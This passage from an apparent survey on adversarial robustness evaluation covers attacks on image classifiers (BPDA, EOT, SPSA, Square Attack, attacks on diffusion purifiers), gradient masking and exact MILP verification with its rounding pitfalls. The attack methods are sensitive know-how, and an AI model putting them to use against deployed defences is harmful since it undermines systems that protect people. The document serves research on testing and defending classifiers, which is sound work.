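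The theoretical argument is also weaker for training than for testing. If the highest cross-entropy in a ball is below log 2, the ball contains no adversarial example, so the usual objective is a valid upper bound on the worst-case error. Robey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on cross-entropy perturbations guarantees no improvement in robustness. Their own objective is a tighter bound, with a value of 0.92 in the two-pixel example compared with 0.97 for the usual one. Both guarantees depend on an attack that finds the true maximum. According to *MMA Training*, the effect of adversarial training with cross-entropy also depends on the budget ε. If ε is small enough for the network, training approximately raises a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If ε is too large, it raises an upper bound, which may leave the distance unchanged.

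Separate losses cannot restore every guarantee either. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss pick the same worst-case perturbation, so the two formulations are identical. Even then, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that no convex loss is consistent in general. Driving a convex loss such as cross-entropy to its worst-case minimum does not always do the same for the worst-case error. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best possible robust classifier is unique in a certain sense.

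Training against a margin-loss attacker has given mixed results in experiments. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) finds that the margin loss produces a somewhat smoother loss surface than cross-entropy, mainly in single-step training. The evidence is a set of plots around randomly chosen images.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a less robust network when the training attack used the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The margin-trained network had slightly higher accuracy under 40-step PGD with the margin loss, at 54.72 per cent against 53.87, but lower accuracy under a much stronger set of attacks, at 48.79 per cent against 50.80. The gap under the stronger attacks is large compared with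 the standard deviation of 0.23 points across ten runs of the cross-entropy method, and it widened to 3.2 points with 500,000 extra training images. Gowal and colleagues read the sharp drop in accuracy between the weaker and stronger attacks as a sign of gradient masking.

Their attack targeted only the top rival class at each step, whereas BETA-AT runs an attack towards every rival class and trains on the most damaging result. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the margin loss as a low-compute substitute for cross-entropy in training, but it doesn't test the more compute-intensive method that Robey and colleagues propose.

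## Networks whose gradients mislead the attack

PGD can fail even with a suitable loss and step size because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist. Training can cause masking by accident, as single-step training does. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three kinds: shattered gradients (from operations with no useful derivative), stochastic gradients (from randomness) and vanishing or exploding gradients (from long computations).

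### Operations with no useful derivative

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones before it enters the network. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 turns one more entry into a 1. The code is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore computes a zero gradient for every pixel, and its signed step leaves the image unchanged. The derivative at a single point does not show how the loss changes when a pixel crosses a threshold, which is the information the attack requires.

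The repair is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, so the logits and the loss are correct. The backward pass replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a thermometer code with l levels, the stand-in for entry k is

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises steadily once the pixel passes the threshold. Rounding it up gives back the code. (The paper prints rounding down, which would make every entry zero.)

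Many defences process the image with an operation that barely changes it, such as JPEG compression. The attack can therefore approximate the operation by the identity function, computing the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applying it to the unprocessed one. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to one decimal place and the loss is twice the rounded value. At 0.52 the true derivative is zero, but the identity approximation gives a slope of 2, so the attack raises the pixel. With steps of 0.02, the first step takes the pixel to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, so the loss stays at 1.0. The second takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises to 1.2.

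The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), or 80 per cent with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0 and 30 per cent. The adversarially trained version did much worse than an ordinary PGD-trained network, which kept 47 per cent accuracy under the same kind of test, because the encoded network had trained against a weaker attack.

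### Randomness

Another defence resizes each 299-by-299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then pads it to 331 by 331, with the photograph at a random position. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. PGD computes the gradient for one of them, but the network will probably use another when it classifies the result. The attack needs the gradient of the average loss over all the combinations.

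Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates that slope. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attack averages the gradients of several randomly drawn versions. Suppose one gradient entry is normally distributed over the randomness, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign 37 per cent of the time, the average of 10 draws 15 per cent, and the average of 40 about 2 per cent.

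When the defence's designers attacked a fixed set of patterns, the network kept 32.8 per cent accuracy. EOT reduced this to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Averaging gradients is not always enough. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, mostly those with small outputs. Athalye and colleagues reported that averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that this test had used a faulty copy of the defence that did not average the network's output over many passes. Against the correct version, the targeted attack succeeded less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps.

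Adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning fooled the pruned network 70 per cent of the time, so perturbations that worked against it did exist. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the pruning in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. They warn that this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), often makes an attack worse because it follows the gradient of a different function.

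### Long computations

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each input towards a more probable image, pixel by pixel, before classifying it. Differentiating through this process multiplies together one factor for each step. A hundred factors of 0.8 give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 give about 8 × 10⁷. At such extremes, the computed gradient can become zero or infinite, and rounding errors can determine even the signs of its components. Because the final image stays close to the input, an attacker can reasonably replace the process with the identity function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this and reduced accuracy from the reported 46 per cent to 9 per cent.

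Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest image that a generator network G can produce, so an attacker can search over the generator's inputs z instead of over pixels. A perfect version of the defence would leave every candidate G(z) unchanged, and the gradient passes through the generator only once. This search found adversarial examples for the perfect version, but the real defence only approximates the nearest image and altered them. BPDA worked better against the real defence but still left the classifier with 55 per cent accuracy.

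### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each had been reported as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
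|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | no useful derivative | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | no useful derivative, some randomness | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | nearest-neighbour search | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomness | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% (0.1% after the erratum) |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
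| PixelDefend | long computation | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | long computation | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel. The table leaves out the versions of three broken defences that were combined with adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, and its proposers did not intend it as a defence.

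### Attacks that use no gradient

An attacker can avoid misleading gradients by measuring how the loss responds to changes of a finite size. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, did this with a method called SPSA. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss a small distance h away in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

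average over v of [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / (2h) · v.

If the loss is linear with gradient g, the fraction equals g · v. Multiplying it by vᵢ gives gᵢ plus the other entries of g with random signs, which cancel out on average. For the pixel at 0.52 in the rounding example, h = 0.05 compares 0.57 with 0.47. These round to 0.6 and 0.5, so the loss differs by 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2/0.1 = 2, the slope that the derivative misses.

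The estimate is noisy in high dimensions. With n random vectors and d entries of similar size, the noise in each entry is about √(d/n) times the entry, or almost five times for a CIFAR-10 image with 128 vectors. The attack therefore takes far more computation than PGD. It still reduced the accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' version of PixelDefend from 75 to 10 per cent at ε = 8/255, and that of a JPEG defence on ImageNet from 15 per cent to zero at ε = 2/255.

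*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The attack picks a square patch of the image at random, changes the perturbation there to new values at the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search continues. The attack needs only the network's output scores, so flat or noisy gradients do not affect it directly.

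An attacker with access to the weights can run gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack and SPSA, but can also use gradients, so PGD should do better than those attacks. Carlini and colleagues say this should hold for almost every image as well as on average. If Square Attack finds an adversarial example where a long PGD run fails, the gradients did not lead PGD to an example that exists. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51 per cent under SPSA and 47 per cent under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. This suggests that the network had little gradient masking, although both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

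### Warning signs and their limits

When a gradient-free or transferred attack beats PGD, PGD has missed some adversarial examples, but the cause may be too few steps or a poor step size rather than misleading gradients. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found that Square Attack was weaker than 500-step PGD against most defences on CIFAR-10 but stronger on MNIST, so Square Attack beating PGD on MNIST does not mark a defence as unusual.

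When SPSA does worse than PGD, the result is often uninformative. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) takes this result as confirmation that almost all its classifiers are free of masking. But it used only 16 random vectors on images with 784 pixels, so the noise in the gradient estimate is about seven times the size of a typical gradient entry. An attack this weak would usually do worse than PGD even if PGD missed many adversarial examples. One type of classifier did fail the test, which is much stronger evidence that its gradients are masked.

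Carlini and colleagues point out that randomised networks can also defeat gradient-free attacks. Transferred attacks can fail for other reasons. Uesato and colleagues tested a classifier combined with a denoiser, which kept 75 per cent accuracy on perturbations computed without the denoiser. Ordinary PGD through both reduced accuracy to zero.

Random sampling can find errors that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the ball. Random changes mostly cancel out, so sampling is a weak attack. If it finds an error where PGD found none, that is strong evidence that PGD is failing, but finding no errors is only weak evidence of robustness.

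**A very large ε does not bring accuracy to zero.** At ℓ∞ ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then assigns them all the same class, which is correct for at most 10 per cent of a balanced ten-class test set. Accuracy above 10 per cent therefore means the attack is failing. In Defense-GAN's original evaluation, the attack produced an error rate of at most 30 per cent even with no limit on the perturbation, which was one reason Athalye and colleagues distrusted the evaluation.

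However, the attack's steps must be large enough in total to cover the distance. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel at most 40/255, less than a third of the way to 0.5, so high accuracy after such a run may only mean that the steps were too short. An accuracy of zero doesn't rule out masking at the usual budget either, because gradients can be misleading near the image and useful farther away.

A one-step attack that beats an iterated one is another warning sign, since the iterated attack could have stopped after one good step. Some researchers also use the stationarity measure c(δ), which is large when an attack has stopped short of a stationary point. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) builds this measure into an automatic test and reports that 92 per cent of the configurations the test flagged did mask their gradients. That figure does not measure how many masked configurations the test missed.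 Thermometer encoding would pass the test, because c(δ) is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

### Purification with diffusion models

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images over many steps, before a classifier labels the result. The defence is random, and its computation is so long that storing every intermediate result for the backward pass takes a lot of memory. The evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which works backwards through the process with little memory but only approximates the gradient. The paper reported up to 5.44 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training.

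*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) identified the adjoint method as a flawed way to attack DiffPure and proposed an attack that approximates the gradient more closely but still does not compute it in full.

*ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest. Under attacks using this gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 42.16 and 49.02 per cent, depending on how much noise DiffPure added.

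The identity stand-in does not solve this problem. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that JPEG compression and simple filters stay close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. When BPDA substitutes the identity for a purifier on the backward pass, it therefore follows the gradient of a very different function.

The evaluation in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 random samples per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. Weaker tests remain in use. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.56 per cent robust accuracy for a purifier on CIFAR-10, but its attack takes 20 steps and approximates the gradient through the purification process. That figure is an upper bound on the purifier's true robust accuracy, which is probably much lower.

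Exact gradients may not be enough either. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that different random purifications can require conflicting perturbations, so averaging gradients over all of them gives a poor attack direction. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, add that testing a single purification understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools the defence 20 per cent of the time, an attacker has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. They find that robustness collapses once the evaluation accounts for this. Part of that collapse comes from a stricter definition of failure, which matters only where an attacker can try again.

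### Masking in some TRADES-trained networks

Masking can also appear in networks that have no random or broken layers and were trained with an established method such as TRADES. TRADES minimises the cross-entropy on clean images plus β times the largest difference an attack can produce between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of these networks.

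| Attack | Ordinary run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Someone who used ten-step PGD to choose between the two networks would pick the one with about half the robust accuracy of the other. Auto-PGD found some of the errors that ten-step PGD missed, but Square Attack found many that Auto-PGD missed, so poor step sizes cannot be the whole explanation.

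Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, it happened in one of ten runs with batches of 128 and in none with the larger batches.

During the unstable periods, c(δ) rose sharply and the network sometimes classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues think the network had adapted to the particular perturbations produced by the training attack, much as happens in single-step training. Some networks recovered on their own. The proposed remedy adds random noise to the training images when c(δ) passes a threshold.

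A gap between PGD and a stronger evaluation can have causes other than gradient masking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a module to remain differentiable so that it would avoid masking. The module raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. An attack with a margin-type loss closed about half of the gap between the two, so the choice of loss explains some of it.

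### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* trains a classifier by sampling a class from its predicted probabilities and rewarding correct choices. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77 per cent accuracy under 250-step ℓ2 PGD with ε = 7, while a conventionally trained one kept 5.00 per cent. Successive gradients during the attack pointed in inconsistent or opposing directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 for the conventional network.

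Other attacks removed almost all of the advantage. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 16.71 per cent for the reinforcement-learning network and 15.42 per cent for the conventional one. Under Square Attack, the figures were 11.96 and 11.6 per cent. Perturbations computed on the conventional network, with the same ℓ2 budget of 7, reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29 per cent. Its robust accuracy within that budget is therefore at most 8.29 per cent, not 55.77 per cent.

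The paper's ℓ∞ results tighten this bound. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most (16/255)√3072 ≈ 3.48. The whole ℓ∞ ball therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 3.5. Signed PGD reduced accuracy to 4.18 per cent in the ℓ∞ ball, but ℓ2 PGD reduced it only to 65.52 per cent in the larger ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 attack therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 61 percentage points.

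The ℓ2 attack also seems to fail on undefended networks. A conventionally trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08 per cent accuracy at ε = 7, a budget that allows an average change of about 32/255 to every pixel value. A failing attack is a simpler explanation for this than the one the paper gives, which is that deeper networks have smoother representations. If the attack is failing, it is a poor basis for comparing training methods.

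For plain reinforcement learning, the evidence does show that adversarial examples remain and are only harder to find. The paper accepts this but still counts the disrupted gradients as a practical defence because they force attackers to do more work. Athalye and colleagues reject that kind of argument, since making adversarial examples slower to find does not make the network more robust. The extra work is also small, because an attacker can train a conventional network and transfer its perturbations to the defended one.

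The benefit of combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 32.41 per cent accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55 per cent for conventional adversarial training. Square Attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot directly explain the difference. But the lead shrank to about one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and conventional training did slightly better on CIFAR-100 under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for conventional training, which could account for some of the gain. The combined network still misled ℓ2 PGD. Its accuracy was 46.91 per cent when the attack used its own gradients, but 22.56 per cent when the attack used gradients from the conventionally trained counterpart.

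## Comparison with exact verification

Comparing two attacks shows which is stronger, but not how many vulnerable images both miss. Counting those requires knowing whether each image has an adversarial example, which a complete verifier can determine when the network is small enough. Most of the exact figures below come from a method that rewrites the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

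### From a ReLU to linear constraints

The weighted sums inside a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need rewriting. Let s be the input of a ReLU and r its output, so that r = max(s, 0), and suppose s always stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u while the image varies within the ball. Tjeng and colleagues give each such unit a binary variable a, which is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero, and four constraints:

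r ≥ s, r ≥ 0, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ s − l(1 − a).

For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 2, the last two become r ≤ 2a and r ≤ s + 1 − a. If a = 0, the third constraint forces r to be 0, and r ≥ s then means the input must be zero or less. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes r ≤ s, so r = s, and r ≥ 0 means the input must be zero or more. The constraints therefore permit exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

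The full program also contains the limits on each pixel, the linear equations of each layer, and the condition that some wrong class outscores the true one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust on that image.

The solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. For the example unit, the highest output allowed is then 2(s + 1)/3, so the graph widens into a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At s = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 2/3. The relaxed program includes every feasible point of the original program, so if it has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and repeats the process on both branches. In the worst case the work doubles with every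 binary variable, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

### Fixing units in advance

A unit whose input cannot change sign within the ball needs no binary variable. Suppose a first-layer unit reads two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, has weights of 10 and −5, and adds a constant of −3. Its input on the clean image is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the input ranges from −1 to 2, as in the example above, so it can change sign and the unit needs a binary variable. With ε = 0.02, the input ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the unit always outputs its input unchanged and is linear within the ball.

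Adding up the extremes in this way is called interval arithmetic. It gives the exact range in the first layer because the pixels vary independently, but in later layers the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose the network contains two copies of the example unit and a later unit subtracts one copy's output from the other's. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it bounds each copy separately. A linear program that uses the triangles gives −2/3 to 2/3, and a program that keeps the binary variables gives exactly 0 but can take far longer. Tjeng and colleagues begin with interval arithmetic and solve a linear program only for units where a tighter range could still help.

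On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the bounds left an average of 121 ReLUs undecided at ε = 0.1. They also eliminated an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong classes, because those classes' highest possible logits were below another class's lowest. For more than 95 per cent of the images, the solver did not need to branch, and it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

These figures depend on the training as well as the architecture. The network came from certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss and so favours networks with tight bounds. A network of the same design trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. On networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues could fix the state of very few ReLUs.

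Tight limits make verification much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each unit's limits with a symmetric range, such as −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 2, every unit needed a binary variable, and the mean verification time rose to 4,598 seconds on the 100 images they tried.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their verifier on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table covers four networks of the convolutional design, each trained with certified training for the budget in its row. Some images that a network classified correctly before perturbation have an adversarial example in the ball. The last column gives the share of these images for which PGD failed to find one.

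| ε | Error on clean images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD failed to find adversarial examples for 27 images that had them. At ε = 0.4, it failed on 976 such images, so it gave a robust accuracy of 60.78 per cent when the true figure was 51.02 per cent. The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, so the differences come entirely from the images PGD missed.

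The PGD attack used a single random start, a weak setting by later standards. More starts would probably have found some of the examples it missed, but the experiment doesn't show how many. The growth down the table could be due to the budget or the network, since both change from row to row.

Certified training does not use PGD examples, so PGD might do better or worse on networks trained on them. The closest comparison is a fully connected network with two layers of 200 units, trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.15. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03 per cent of the test images. The exact figure is 9.68 per cent in one version of the paper and 9.74 per cent in another, so PGD missed about 12 per cent of the vulnerable images, about the same share as on the certified network at that ε.

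The comparison is less conclusive for the convolutional network trained on PGD examples. PGD found errors on 4.10 per cent of images and the verifier found them on 4.21 per cent, but the verifier reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on another 3 per cent. PGD therefore missed errors on between 11 and 311 images.

PGD also missed adversarial examples on colour photographs. On a CIFAR-10 network from certified training, with a small perturbation budget of ε = 2/255, it found errors on 48.23 per cent of the 10,000 test images. The true figure is at least 49.84 per cent, so PGD missed errors on at least 161 images.

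An exact method gives exact answers only if it finishes. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with GLPK, a free one, the verifier found errors on 3.50 per cent of images for the first network in the table, fewer than PGD did, and left almost 4 per cent undecided.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show a handwritten 2 that a network still classified correctly after a PGD attack. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that changed the network's answer.

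### Why the misses cluster near the edge

Tjeng and colleagues computed the distance from each vulnerable image to its nearest adversarial example, grouped the images by distance in intervals of 0.01, and measured how often PGD succeeded in each group. PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest example was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε.

Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. If the budget is 0.4 and the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.05, adversarial examples are likely to fill a large part of the ball, and many starting points lead to one. If the nearest is at 0.39, adversarial examples can occupy only a thin region near the edge of the ball.

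A small region of errors can be easy to find. On a linear classifier with two classes, PGD reaches the worst corner from any starting point, even if that corner is the only error in the ball. The clustering therefore suggests that on these networks, the gradients over much of the ball lead to points that are still classified correctly. Consistent with this, when the nearest adversarial example was at the same distance and well inside the ball, PGD succeeded more often on networks trained for smaller budgets.

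Robust training aims to push adversarial examples out of the ball, but if it only partly succeeds, it could leave many of them just inside, where PGD is weakest. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many of its nearest adversarial examples as possible just within ε, so that it would look robust under PGD while still being vulnerable.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks in a similar way, but to test verifiers. For half of their inputs, they chose a random perturbation with every entry at least a set fraction of ε. They then trained each network to misclassify these perturbed inputs while correctly classifying everything that a PGD-style attack found nearby.

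Two details made this work. The first goal required the network to misclassify the planted point by only a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier for attacks to find. The second goal used perturbations from several recent rounds of training, because fixing only the newest ones tended to undo earlier fixes. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 examples in 26 networks. Because of this selection, these networks can't be used to estimate how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks, but they show that ordinary training methods can produce errors hidden from strong attacks.

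### Provably minimal adversarial examples

An exact solver can also measure how far an attack is from the smallest perturbation that works. This was the purpose of the binary search with the Reluplex solver by Carlini and colleagues. The attack they examined was Carlini and Wagner's, which has no fixed budget. It uses gradients to minimise

size of δ + c · max(highest other logit − target's logit, 0),

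where the constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class.

The experiment used ten MNIST images, with all nine wrong classes as targets for each, which gives 90 searches per network and norm. The table shows the average distances for the searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
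| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On the ordinary network only six ℓ1 searches finished, too few for a useful average.

Individual results could be much worse than the averages. In many cases the minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's distance, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21 to 47 per cent across target classes. The attack tended to do badly on several targets for the same image. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the best example and then settled at a worse one.

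The result again depended on the starting point. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step from the image towards the known minimum, gradient descent then reached it. Random first steps did not help significantly. Restarts would therefore have been a poor remedy here, because random steps seldom took the useful direction.

These distances fit the pattern in PGD's misses. If an attack always needs a perturbation 10 per cent larger than the minimum, then at a budget of ε it misses only images whose nearest adversarial example is between 0.91ε and ε away. A modest error in distance can still cause many misses if many images fall in that range for a given network.

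Carlini and colleagues read their results as support for the claim that first-order attacks are "universal". Their evidence is limited because the network had only 24 units per hidden layer and fewer than 100 in total, the attack was not PGD, and all the images came from one easy dataset. The claim also covers only gradient-based attacks, so an exact solver can find a better adversarial example without contradicting it.

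On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack's figures, 0.042 and 0.18, gave almost the same factor. Adversarial training had therefore moved the adversarial examples further away rather than just hiding them from this attack, which is how single-step training lets a network defeat FGSM. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training.

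### Rounding errors and faulty proofs

Many verification algorithms assume that a network computes with real numbers, but the network that people run rounds its results. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart. A verifier might correctly prove that the true class's logit always exceeds the others by at least 10⁻⁹, but if the logits are about 10, rounding can still produce a tie or reverse the order.

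The rounding also depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers are subtracted first. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network and image can produce slightly different logits on different machines.

This caused trouble at the annual verification contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one that accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. Two of the seven tools swapped places in the rankings between the two sets.

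If a checker tolerates inputs slightly outside the ball, one tool can prove that the ball contains no adversarial example while another submits one from just beyond the edge, and both answers count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must now satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation, because the reference software rounds too.

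The solver's arithmetic can also introduce errors, because solvers usually accept values that are very close to whole numbers for variables that should be whole. If a solver treats a = 0.00001 as zero and a unit's upper limit u is 10,000, the constraint r ≤ u·a lets a supposedly inactive unit output up to 0.1. Tight limits reduce this risk as well as the running time.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary software bugs. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of image networks, and the organisers later traced the result to a fault in its use of an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample in that set, so the results did not expose the mistake. The hidden examples in SoundnessBench address this problem, because any proof of robustness on those inputs must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues used them to find bugs in Marabou and two other leading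 verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

Contest results since then give some idea of how common errors are. In 2026, tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result in the main track and NeuralSAT had 94, though these counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

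Errors of this kind can affect the claim that an image is robust when the solver finds no adversarial example for it, because that claim depends on the solver's arithmetic. The counts of PGD's misses do not, since adversarial examples are easy to check on the real network.

### Missed attacks and loose proofs

The gap between an attack's results and a verifier's can include both vulnerable images that the attack failed to break and robust images that the verifier failed to certify. Exact verification distinguishes the two. Before the work of Tjeng and colleagues, the best upper bounds on error for their four convolutional networks came from a faster verifier that used linear relaxations without branching. The table splits the gap between PGD and that verifier into these two kinds of image, in percentage points.

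| ε | Total gap | Missed by PGD | Robust but uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

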